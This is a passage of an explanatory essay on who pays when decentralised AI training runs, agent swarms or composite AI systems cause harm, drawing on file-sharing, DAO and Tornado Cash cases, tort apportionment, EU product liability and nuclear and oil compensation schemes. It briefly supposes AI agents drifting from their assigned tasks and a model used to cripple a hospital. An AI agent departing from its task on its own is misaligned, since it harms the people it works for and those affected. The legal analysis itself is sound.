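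The decision did not change *vicarious liability*, which applies to someone who profits directly from another person's infringement and has the right and ability to supervise it. Cox had already won on this point in the appeals court because it did not profit directly from its subscribers' piracy.

### Organisations that live on a blockchain

Some cryptocurrency projects call themselves *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs). A DAO has no board of directors. Its token holders vote on what it should do, and *smart contracts* (programs stored on a blockchain) carry out many of its transactions.

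Ooki DAO ran a trading platform. The company bZeroX had operated the underlying software from 2019 to 2021, before the DAO took over, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO itself for running the platform illegally. Because a DAO has no office that can receive legal papers, the CFTC delivered them through the help chat on Ooki DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Outside groups objected, but the judge accepted this method. According to Proskauer, another law firm, the CFTC had alleged enough facts to treat Ooki DAO as an *unincorporated association*, a group that can be sued even though nobody registered it.

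Nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO, so the CFTC won by default in June 2023. The judge imposed a penalty of $643,542 and permanent trading bans. According to a statement by the CFTC (2023), the order also applied to companies that hosted the DAO's website or registered its address. Such an order can take a website offline but leaves the smart contracts on the blockchain. The case is a fairly weak precedent because the judge did not have to weigh a defence.

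Lido DAO did put up a defence, of a sort. Lido pools its customers' cryptocurrency and uses it as collateral to earn rewards for checking transactions, keeping 5% of the rewards. Andrew Samuels, who had bought about 132 of its tokens and sold them at a loss, sued the DAO and four investment firms for selling unregistered securities. A company called Dolphin told the court that Lido was merely software that ran without human management. (A proposal on Goverland, a site for DAO votes, had asked Lido's token holders for 200,000 DAI, worth about $200,000, to pay Dolphin and its lawyers. That is an odd request to make of the owners of something that nobody owns.)

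The judge was unimpressed. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO, et al* (2024), he pointed out that Lido allegedly took votes, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a *general partnership*, whether or not they intend to. Each partner can then be liable for everything the partnership owes. (How partners and others divide such a bill comes later.)

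Three of the investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, remained in the case because Samuels plausibly alleged that they took part in governing Lido. The fourth, Robot Ventures, was dismissed because he alleged little more than that it had bought tokens and that Lido had called it a strategic partner. The judge decided only whether the case could proceed, not whether anyone was actually a partner. Lido kept operating, but a government could use Samuels's partnership theory to pursue large investment firms that a court can easily find, rather than founders in Cyprus, the Cocos Islands and unknown locations.

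Making token holders liable for taking part in governance also gives cautious ones a reason never to vote. Members of a decentralised training run might then abstain when they should vote to shut it down. A law that applied this theory of liability to AI networks would therefore need to protect people who vote to stop a run.

### Tornado Cash

Three developers launched Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency *mixer*, in 2019. Mondaq's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* explains that users deposit cryptocurrency into a common pool and later withdraw it to a different address, so outsiders cannot tell whose money went where. This protects honest people's privacy but is also useful to thieves. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, alleging that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered more than $7 billion through it.

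Six users of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixing service, sued the U.S. Treasury for sanctioning it, according to Morgan Lewis (2024). They won in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit in *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), which concerned smart contracts that the developers had made unchangeable. The sanctions law let the Treasury block "property". *What is “property”?* (2024), on the legal blog 600 Camp, summarises the court's reasoning that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody could own contracts that nobody, including their developers, could change, remove or control. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

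The government lost because no one could shut the contracts down. The ruling offers only limited reassurance to anyone who wants to build an AI network that no one can stop, because the court was interpreting one word in one law, and Congress could change that law. The ruling also protected only the contracts, not the people who wrote them.

One of them, Roman Storm, went on trial in New York in 2025. The jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. His lawyers asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him. At a hearing in April 2026 they relied on the Cox decision, arguing that Storm's knowledge of misuse did not prove criminal intent. Prosecutors responded that Storm had deployed, maintained and updated the service and collected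 millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

Failla asked whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime, and the prosecutor said no. When she asked about maintaining it, he suggested that this could be a crime. His answer would make a developer's criminal liability depend largely on what they did after the launch. However, a Justice Department official had said after the verdict that the department would bring no new cases over truly decentralised software that merely automates transactions between users, so the government's position is unclear.

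In late August 2026 Failla had still not ruled on the acquittal, and she moved the retrial on the two undecided charges to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm also awaits sentencing on his one conviction, which carries up to five years in prison. The FBI still wanted a second developer, Roman Semenov, at the time of the verdict, according to Blockworks' *Tornado Cash developer found guilty on 1 count in partial verdict* (2025).

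In May 2024, a Dutch court had already sentenced the third, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering. The judge called Tornado Cash "by its nature and design, a tool intended for criminals", a much harsher view of the software than the American prosecutors took at Storm's hearing. None of these prosecutions could remove the unchangeable contracts, and Storm could not switch them off even if a court ordered him to.

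Cases against ordinary mixers are simpler. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a US appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated the mixer Bitcoin Fog. The parties disputed whether the evidence linked him to the service and whether the government had tried him in the right place.

### Coordinators, contributors and publishers

Continuing control hurt defendants most in these cases. Napster ran its index, Lido's investors allegedly influenced decisions, and prosecutors stressed Storm's updates. Grokster shows that a company can give up control and still be liable if it promoted the unlawful use. Profit strengthened several of the cases but was rarely enough alone. It was not enough against Cox, which collected monthly fees, or Robot Ventures, which presumably hoped to make money on its tokens. Knowledge has become the weakest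 basis for liability, at least in copyright law.

Nearly all of these points would count against the coordinator of a decentralised training run. Covenant AI changed the training settings during the Covenant-72B run, much as Storm updated his software, and could have ended the official run. If a coordinator advertised for help building a forbidden superintelligence, the advertisement would also be evidence of inducement. Calling the network decentralised would not help much. The Lido ruling suggests that a judge would look at who actually made decisions, which was also the main dispute when Covenant AI left Bittensor.

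A coordinator who truly gave up control would have a better defence, but the Fifth Circuit did not rule that a person who launches an uncontrollable program escapes responsibility for launching it.

It is less clear how Cox applies to those who contribute compute. A cloud company that rents machines to the public resembles Cox, since it has many lawful customers and often cannot see what they are doing. Under the majority's approach, it would probably not be liable even if it suspected that a few of them had joined a forbidden run. An owner who installs the network's software and joins a named run would know, after a public notice about the run, exactly what the machine was helping to build. Sotomayor's approach might treat that knowledge as intent, but the majority's might not, because a GPU has many lawful uses and the owner may not have encouraged anyone. The owner could still be liable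 as a participant in the training and not just a supplier, a question the Court did not have to decide in Cox.

Joint ownership, as in Long's Protocol Learning, would worsen contributors' legal position, because selling access to a shared model closely resembles carrying on a business for profit as co-owners. A contributor who owned 1% of the model and voted on how to train it could be in much the same position as Dragonfly. The Covenant-72B contributors had no vote, so they look more like hired workers. Volunteers who gave a model away would probably not be a business partnership, but a court might still treat their group as an unincorporated association, as one did with Ooki DAO.

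Ordinary participants have some reason to worry about how far prosecutors might go. According to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, a prosecutor at Storm's hearing implied that people might be liable if Tornado Cash had mixed their money with criminals' money. If prosecutors applied the same reasoning to AI, someone who thought they were helping to train a medical assistant could be at risk.

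Publishers of weights would usually have the strongest defence. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony could sell its Betamax video recorder even though some buyers would use it to copy programmes illegally, because many others would only record something to watch later. A general-purpose model likewise has many lawful uses, and its publisher cannot control the copies. A publisher could lose this protection by marketing the model as a hacking tool, or by training one that was good for little else. Regularly updating the model and collecting fees from companies that host it would also make the publisher look more like Storm as prosecutors describe him. A publisher would therefore be legally safest if it released the weights once and never updated them, even if the model later needed a safety fix.

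### Why AI is different

In most of these cases the technology was legal and only some of its uses were illegal. The Betamax defence works because a court can distinguish the recorder from its use for piracy. A ban on superintelligence would forbid the technology itself, so the coordinator could not defend itself by arguing that a superintelligence could also cure diseases. The coordinator would be breaking the law directly, so a court would not need to ask whether it had induced somebody else to break it.

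Congress could also decide how far responsibility extends beyond the coordinator. In Cox, the justices were reluctant to expand liability that the Copyright Act does not mention, and they noted that Congress ordinarily creates such liability expressly. If a ban stated that anyone who knowingly supplies computing power to a forbidden run is responsible, Cox would be no obstacle, though the Constitution would still require fair notice.

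The slowness of courts is a harder problem. The authorities arrested Storm in August 2023, and his retrial will begin 44 months later if the date holds, while the whole Covenant-72B training run took about three months. Judges can issue emergency orders much faster than they can hold trials, but they need someone to give the orders to. An order would be of little use if it arrived after a dangerous model had spread.

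Partial success is also worth much less with superhuman AI. The notices to Cox date from more than a decade after Napster closed, so file sharing survived the lawsuits, and Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts survived the sanctions. Enforcement probably still reduced piracy and money laundering, which was worthwhile because halving either one roughly halves the harm it does.

Superintelligence might do most of its harm the first time anyone built it. Suppose ten groups are trying, and each independently has a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

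1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If the courts stopped nine of the groups, the chance of catastrophe would still be 20%. The government would have failed at that level of risk, even though a record company would be delighted to get rid of nine-tenths of piracy.

Large training runs should be much easier to deter than music piracy, however. Anyone with a home computer could use Grokster, but a contributor who rented eight B200s for the whole Covenant-72B run would have spent about $108,000 at Cruz's price of $50 an hour, and a run near the frontier would need far more machines. People who can supply such hardware usually have businesses and property to lose, and many take part only because they expect to be paid. A few credible prosecutions might persuade most of them to leave, whereas the U.S. Supreme Court observed that suing individual pirates "does little to stem the tide".

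This advantage largely disappears once a model is finished. A swarm of small open-weight models on home computers would be about as hard to stop through the courts as file sharing was.

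## Dividing liability among many contributors

If a collectively built AI does harm, its victims have to show who should pay and how much. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the idea to AI agents, which several parties usually help to develop and run. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same problem to make accountability hard to track in large networks of agents.

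In the earlier example, a stranger uses a model from a training run with 200 contributors to cripple a hospital's computers. Suppose the attack costs the hospital $120 million and nobody can find the stranger, so the hospital sues the contributors for *negligence*. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), American law generally requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and damage. The breach must also be a factual cause of the damage and be closely enough connected to it, which often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable.

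A contributor who lent one GPU has a good defense to most of this. Lending a GPU is lawful and not obviously careless. The usual test of factual cause is whether the harm would have happened *but for* the defendant's act, and without this contributor the training run would have finished slightly later or somebody else would have joined instead. Most of the other contributors could make the same argument. The hospital could therefore prove that the contributors together made the model and still lose against nearly all of them.

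Courts make an exception to the but-for test for harms with more than one sufficient cause. If two careless people each start a fire, and either fire would have burned down the house, both can be liable even though neither fire passes the test. But one GPU would not have been enough to train the model, so the exception doesn't obviously cover the GPU's owner. Other doctrines make it easier to prove causation or collect damages, but most apply only to people who did something wrong.

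### Paying the whole loss or a share

Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one wrongdoer, who must then recover shares from the others. Under *several liability*, each wrongdoer owes only its own share. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 1% at fault, defendant A is 1% at fault and defendant B is 98% at fault. The victim's own fault reduces the claim to $99,000, all of which the victim can collect from A under joint and several liability. Under several liability, A owes only $1,000, and if B has no money, the victim gets nothing more.

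American states disagree about which rule is fairer. In *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978), California's supreme court kept joint and several liability but let a defendant who paid more than its share recover from the others in proportion to their fault. In *McIntyre v. Balentine* (1992), Tennessee's supreme court declared joint and several liability obsolete once juries could divide fault by percentage. Some states compromise by making a defendant liable for all the damages only if it bears at least 51% of the fault. In a decentralised run, perhaps only the coordinator would ever reach 51%, so each contributor would owe only its own share.

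Joint and several liability would help victims most when the harm comes from a composite system, because these systems usually involve a few companies that have money. Those companies can also agree in advance how to share a loss, which strangers in a swarm cannot do.

Joint and several liability would be harshest on the co-owners of a network. If a court treated them as a general partnership, as the judge thought possible for Lido DAO, each could owe the full damages without having been careless. Partners normally split losses among themselves in the same proportions as profits. Someone who owned 1% of a model under Long's Protocol Learning might therefore have to pay the hospital $120 million and then search for the other owners to recover $118.8 million.

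Jurors who divide fault by percentage may also blame the wrong party. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, so the participants had to reassign that blame. In 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, they moved at least some of the blame to the victim or the AI's user instead of assigning it all to the company that deployed the system.

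Every 10 percentage points of blame that jurors moved from the AI to the hospital would reduce the hospital's claim by $12 million. Joint and several liability can't prevent that, because courts deduct the victim's own share of fault first, but it does protect a victim when jurors shift blame to a user who has no money. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest applying it to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Their evidence is limited, since participants read short scenarios with one deployer and one user, and real jurors discuss a case before deciding.

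### Acting together

A person can also be liable for harm that someone else directly caused, if they acted together. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, covers anyone who carries out a common plan with the wrongdoer. It also covers anyone who gives the wrongdoer substantial help, either while knowing that the wrongdoer is breaching a duty or while breaching a duty of their own.

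In *Orser v. George* (1967), three hunters fired at a bird in the direction of another person, and a bullet killed that person. It came from a gun that two of the hunters had taken turns using. The third had used a different gun, so he could not have fired that bullet, but a California appeals court let the case against him continue because he might have knowingly helped or encouraged the others.

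Contributors to a training run have a common plan, but a plan to train a model is not normally a plan to do anything wrong. That would change if the run were illegal or an authority had publicly warned that it was dangerous. Contributors who knowingly stayed could still argue that their help was not substantial. That argument would be easier for a student with one GPU than for a cloud company with a thousand. Holding contributors liable for knowing, substantial help is closer to Justice Sotomayor's approach in the Cox case than to the majority's, but Cox was about copyright, so courts would not have to follow it in an ordinary injury case.

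The vendors in a composite system usually have no common plan, because each just sells to the same customer. The owners in a swarm may not know that the others exist. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about a harmful drug, the Supreme Court of California refused to treat manufacturers as acting together merely because they had relied on one another's tests and marketing methods. Otherwise, almost any company could be liable for the products of its entire industry.

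*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses the law of concerted action differently, to decide who is responsible when a person works with an agent. If the agent is only a tool, the ordinary rules for defective products apply. If it helps plan the work, the closest comparison is a contractor or professional adviser. If it drifts from the task on its own, Yao compares it to an employee who leaves their work to do something unrelated, for which the employer may not be liable, and also looks to strict product liability. This approach is helpful for analysing one user and one agent, but it is harder to apply to a swarm, where an agent may have drifted because of messages from a hundred others.

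### When only one of them did it

The leading case on *alternative liability* is the Supreme Court of California's *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Charles Summers went quail hunting with two men who both fired in his direction. The shot that injured his eye came from only one gun, but nobody could tell which. Both men had been careless, and if each could avoid liability by blaming the other, Summers would get nothing. The court therefore required each man to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss, and the court left them to divide it between themselves.

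This rule could work for some composite systems. Suppose an orchestrator sends the same job to three vendors' models, one of them deletes a hospital's records, and no log shows which. If all three vendors had carelessly omitted the same safeguard, a court could require each to prove that its model did not delete the records. The rule does not fit a decentralised training run, where the software averages everyone's work into one model and no single contributor caused the harm. In a swarm, one agent may well have caused the harm, but most of the owners were probably not careless, and the hospital might find only a few of them.

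The drug in Sindell was DES, which doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer many years later in the daughters of women who had taken it. Judith Sindell could not find out which of about 200 companies had made her mother's pills, and only five were before the court. Since the company responsible might not be among them, the judges thought it unfair to make any of the five pay the whole loss. They created *market-share liability* instead. If Sindell sued companies with a substantial share of the market, each would pay a percentage of her loss equal to its own share, unless it proved that it had not made the pills.

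The judges reasoned that each company's total payments would roughly match the harm it had done. If a company had 30% of the market and 1,000 women each lost $1 million, it would pay $300,000 in each case, or $300 million in total. Its pills probably injured about 300 of the women, so the total would be about right even though the amount in each case would be wrong. Justice Frank Richardson dissented, partly because a company might have to pay a woman it had probably not injured.

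This averaging doesn't work for a single AI disaster. If one of 1,000 agents running on the same open-weight model attacks the hospital, charging every owner a thousandth of the loss makes 999 of them pay for harm they did not cause. If they should pay because all the owners took the same risk, it would make more sense to charge them before anything went wrong, as an insurer does. The judges in Sindell also relied on the fact that the companies had used an identical formula. Copies of a model start out identical, but their owners give them different tools and instructions.

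Sindell also argued for *industry-wide liability*, which a federal court in New York had proposed in *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972) after exploding blasting caps injured 13 children. Six manufacturers made up nearly the whole American industry. They had followed the same safety standard and left some safety work to their trade association, so they had arguably controlled the risk together. The court warned that the same approach might be very unreasonable in a decentralised industry with countless small producers, and that warning would rule out most swarms. A training run is somewhat closer to the blasting-cap industry because its contributors all rely on one validator to check their work, but unlike the manufacturers, they may have no say in how it checks.

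### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people for damage caused by a defective product, however careful it was. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Models already on the market by then generally remain under the old rules. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the original date of 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026 because neither the old rules nor the new ones covered products placed on the market that day.

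The new definition of a product in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly includes software. According to the directive's opening explanatory notes, called recitals, this applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

A start-up that sells a composite system is liable as its manufacturer, even if the defect was in one vendor's model. The vendor is also liable if its defective model made the whole product defective and was included with the start-up's consent. The vendor can defend itself by proving that the problem came from the start-up's design or instructions. This defence matters because models that work properly on their own may be dangerous in combination. However, a court must also consider how other products used alongside a model will foreseeably affect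 it.

The start-up might argue that nobody could have discovered the danger, given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. The Directive allows that defence, although member states can exclude it for some products. The recitals also provide that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The defence would therefore be strongest if the start-up had tested the combination thoroughly.

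In a decentralised run, the coordinator would probably be the manufacturer if it supplied the model commercially. The Directive defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that becomes part of a product, and a contributor's pseudo-gradient might just qualify. An honest contributor should still face little risk of liability, because the update would have to be defective and make the model defective. A saboteur's update might meet both conditions. No court has yet ruled on this reading.

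Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. If product-safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. This test does not depend on compute, so a company that removed a model's safeguards could count as a manufacturer even if it used far less than the third of the original training compute that the Commission's AI Act guidelines use as a benchmark. It would not be liable for defects in parts of the product that its modification did not affect.

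When several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the whole loss from any of them. Whoever pays can then seek money from the others under national law. A small software company can have its customer agree not to seek money from it, but the victim can still sue the small company directly. A manufacturer owes the victim the same amount even if somebody else, such as a hacker, helped to cause the damage. If the model used in the hospital attack was defective, its manufacturer therefore could not reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker. It is much harder to say whether a general-purpose model is defective because it can help an attacker.

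The Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product, the company is liable, but the volunteers who wrote the software are not. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, as does collecting personal data for most purposes other than improving the software. A network like Covenant AI's would be hard to classify because it gave its model away but paid contributors in tokens that people could sell. If hobbyists ran a swarm on their own computers using a volunteer-made model, the exemption would leave the victims without a manufacturer to sue.

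The hospital would need some other law to recover its $120 million, because only natural persons can claim under the Directive. An injured patient could claim, but not for property used exclusively for professional purposes or for data used professionally.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The hospital's own claim, and any claim against a careless user who made no product, therefore still depend mainly on national law.

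### Calculating shares

Legal doctrines say who can owe money but rarely give a formula for each party's share. Mathematicians have one in the *Shapley value*, which averages each party's marginal contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined. *MACIE* (2025), a paper on explaining the behaviour of groups of AI agents, gives the formula for party i among n parties:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

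The sum runs over every group S that excludes party i. v(S) is the loss the group could cause by itself, so the last bracket is the loss party i adds by joining. The fraction is the probability that the members of S, and no one else, join before party i if all orders are equally likely. The shares always add up to the total loss, parties with identical roles pay the same, and a party that never adds to the loss pays nothing.

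Suppose the hospital's $120 million loss required a model developer, an orchestrator and either of two compute contributors, A and B. Four parties can join in 24 orders. A completes the dangerous group only if the developer and the orchestrator have both joined and B has not, which happens in two orders. A's share is therefore

2/24 × $120 million = $10 million.

B's share is the same. The developer and orchestrator were equally necessary, so they divide the remaining $100 million and owe $50 million each.

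The shares change dramatically with more contributors. Suppose there are 70, the number of IDs that took part in the Covenant-72B run, and any k of them would have been enough. The contributors are charged only in the orders where the developer and the orchestrator both arrive before the k-th contributor, so their joint share is

k × (k + 1) / (72 × 71).

| Contributors needed | Joint share of all 70 | Each contributor owes | Developer and orchestrator each owe |
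|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 0.04% | $670 | $59.98 million |
| Any 35 | 25% | $420,000 | $45.2 million |
| All 70 | 97% | $1.67 million | $1.67 million |

The Shapley value assigns contributors almost no share of the liability when anyone could have done the job, and a share equal to the developer's when each could have prevented the harm by refusing. Both results are reasonable, but a court would need to know how many contributors the training run needed. Covenant-72B kept a few spare peers, so losing one made no difference. With a tenth of its peers, the run might have taken years or produced a worse model, and the court would have to decide whether that still counted as the same harm.

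Contributors could also manipulate the calculation by splitting their hardware between accounts. If A were the only compute contributor, all three remaining parties would be necessary and A would owe $40 million. If A registered its hardware as two accounts, either of which could have completed the run alone, the two accounts would together owe only $20 million. A court would therefore have to count owners rather than accounts, which even the organisers of Covenant-72B could not do reliably.

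A deeper objection is that the Shapley value measures contribution and doesn't account for fault. A developer that tested its model for a year and an orchestrator that ignored obvious warnings would each owe $50 million. A court could start from the calculation and adjust it for fault, but it would need another principle to decide how much.

### Compute shares and insolvent parties

Dividing the loss by compute share would be simpler, because a network that pays for computation already keeps records of it. Suppose A supplied 900 GPUs and B supplied 100. The table shows what each would pay, in millions of dollars, including when only B has money.

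| Rule | Developer | Orchestrator | A | B | Hospital receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability by Shapley value, everyone solvent | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 120 |
| Several liability by compute share, everyone solvent | 0 | 0 | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Several liability by Shapley value, only B solvent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Several liability by compute share, only B solvent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
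| Joint and several liability, only B solvent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Compute share is a poor way to divide the whole loss, because the people who designed the model and turned it into a weapon would pay nothing. It makes more sense for dividing the contributors' $20 million, of which A would owe $18 million and B $2 million. It has no obvious use in a composite system, where most of the compute went into training the models long before anyone combined them.

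The cases with insolvent contributors show why the choice between several liability and joint and several liability often matters more than the formula for dividing the loss. With several liability, the hospital would bear at least 90% of the loss. With joint and several liability, B would pay for all of it, although it supplied a tenth of the compute. The judges in Summers preferred to burden a careless defendant rather than an innocent victim. That argument is strong if B knew the training run was dangerous, but weak if B reasonably believed it was helping to train a medical assistant.

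A compromise is to spread an insolvent party's share over the solvent ones. If the developer alone could not pay, the other three would cover its $50 million in proportion to their Shapley shares. The orchestrator would then owe about $85.7 million, and A and B about $17.1 million each. But when B is the only solvent party, this has the same result as joint and several liability.

Joint and several liability would give cloud companies a strong reason to investigate the runs they supply, but also a reason to leave the network. If every contributor with money left, the network might consist only of people who couldn't pay damages, and its next victim would collect very little unless insurance or a compensation fund paid.

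### Proving who caused what

Any formula for dividing liability needs evidence, and each party usually has only some of it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users know best how they will use an AI system but may not know about weaknesses that arose earlier in its development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is uncertain whether existing liability law can handle harms from AI, partly because they are hard to trace to particular design choices.

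One response is to put the burden of proof on the companies. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) considers a harm with five contributors: one company supplied the data, others trained, fine-tuned and deployed the model, and a user caused the damage. It recommends a rule based on Superfund, the American law on cleaning up polluted land, under which each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. It would also reduce a developer's liability if somebody later removed the safeguards. That seems fair when the safeguards are difficult to remove, but a developer that publishes its weights can easily foresee that someone will remove them.

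*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering who controls each layer of an AI system, from the computers to the records of its conduct, so that liability for a failure falls on whoever controls the layer that failed. This would save victims much of the work of identifying the companies behind a composite system. It would be less useful if every layer worked as intended and the harm came from the combination of layers.

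Logs could provide more direct evidence. Yao would rely mainly on the record of messages between a person and an agent to show where the agent departed from its task. But even a complete log may not make the cause obvious. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) gave language models the full logs of failed group tasks and asked them to identify the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. The models read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or narrowed it down by repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake.

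According to *DoVer* (2025), the best models at first found the step with the decisive mistake less than 10% of the time. Better instructions raised GPT-4o's score from 6% to 24%. These models are old, and current ones may do better, but some of the difficulty comes from the question itself. In 14 cases where the correct answer was uncertain, GPT-4o's answer matched the official one 24% of the time, and the more advanced GPT-5's matched only 7% of the time. A better model can't settle the matter for a court if careful people disagree about which mistake was decisive.

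A court may not always need to find the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes that task from the easier one of finding the right agent, which may appear many times in a log. Finding the agent could be enough to identify a defendant, though the victim would probably still need to examine the step to prove carelessness. The logs in DoVer also came from agents that took turns, whereas thousands of agents in a swarm may act at the same time, and their messages may be on computers with different owners.

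An expert could test causation more rigorously by running the events again without one of the agents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses this method to calculate Shapley values. It replays the original record until the removed agent's first turn, then lets the remaining agents produce new messages while the removed one does nothing or gives a standard response. Calculating exact Shapley values requires a result for every possible group of agents, and the number of groups rises from 16 with four agents to more than a million with 20. The expert would also need the same versions of all the models, which their vendors might have changed or withdrawn by the time of the trial.

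The same test would be impractical for a large training run such as Covenant-72B's. Repeating that run 70 times, with one contributor missing each time, would cost between $140 million and $210 million in hardware rental alone, which is more than the hospital lost. Payment records could show which accounts made the run's submissions, of which there were about 105,000, but neither these records nor the validator's scores show which submissions helped the model learn to attack a hospital.

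If every agent had the kind of verified identity that Tomašev and colleagues propose for their market, a victim could find out whose agent sent a particular command. That identity would not show whether the owner asked for the command, whether another agent suggested it, or whether the attack would have succeeded without it. It could also mislead a court if somebody had impersonated the agent, as people could on Moltbook.

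The European Union uses presumptions to help victims with these difficulties. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective. The recitals to the EU rules extend this presumption to products that lack legally required logging equipment. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its connection to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can still try to prove otherwise. These rules could help an injured patient sue the start-up behind a composite system, but they don't help against a hobbyist in a swarm who has not manufactured anything.

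## Paying for harm when no responsible party can be reached

Even if the hospital wins its $120 million case against everyone who helped train the model, it may collect nothing. Some contributors are anonymous accounts on a blockchain, others live in countries that won't enforce the judgment, and the student with one GPU has no money. Joint and several liability helps only if the hospital can find at least one defendant who can pay.

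Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that people harmed by AI are likely to have no responsible party they can reach, because developers, deployers and victims are often in different countries while liability law is mostly national. Governments faced a similar difficulty with nuclear power stations and oil tankers, where one accident could bankrupt whoever caused it, so they decided in advance who would pay.

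### Nuclear accidents

The operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident regardless of fault, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights*. Under an arrangement lawyers call *channelling*, victims claim against the operator, whom everybody can identify, and the law may shield the companies that supplied the plant. Under the Paris Convention, a treaty among mostly European countries, operators must be liable for at least €700 million, and a supplementary treaty provides public money up to €1.5 billion.

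The American system, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, also makes operators pay for one another's accidents. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the US nuclear regulator, describes two tiers. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. After a $2 billion accident, the site's insurers would pay $500 million, and each reactor's owner would owe

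$1.5 billion ÷ 95 ≈ $15.8 million per reactor.

The two tiers hold about $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a permitted surcharge, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the industry's liability ends at that total. Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million, roughly half of what the first tier then held. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses almost immediately, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. The much larger second tier would be much harder to collect, since the owners would have to raise the money after a disaster that might also have damaged their own businesses.

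### Oil spills

A tanker's owner is also liable without fault and must carry insurance, but only up to a limit that depends on the ship's tonnage. If that is not enough, victims can claim from the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), which governments manage and the oil industry finances. REMPEC's *IOPC Funds*, a summary by a Mediterranean pollution-response centre, puts the total available at about $286 million per spill, or just over $1 billion in countries that have joined an extra fund.

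The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists contributions of £34.5 million due in March 2026, an average of about 2.4 pence for each of the 1.43 billion tonnes these companies received in 2024. The companies pay even if they have done nothing wrong. They benefit from the trade, and the authorities can identify and bill them.

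This arrangement has already paid for an oil spill with no identifiable culprit. In February 2024, a tug was towing the barge Gulfstream from Panama to Guyana when the barge began to list. The crew let it go, and it drifted for three days before running aground off Tobago, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *TT receives nearly $44m in compensation for 2024 Tobago oil spill* (2026). Investigators have never established who owned the barge or where it was registered, and it had no insurer. By the end of 2025, the fund had paid nearly 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (about US$6.5 million). Claims then totalled US$48.5 million, and many were still being assessed.

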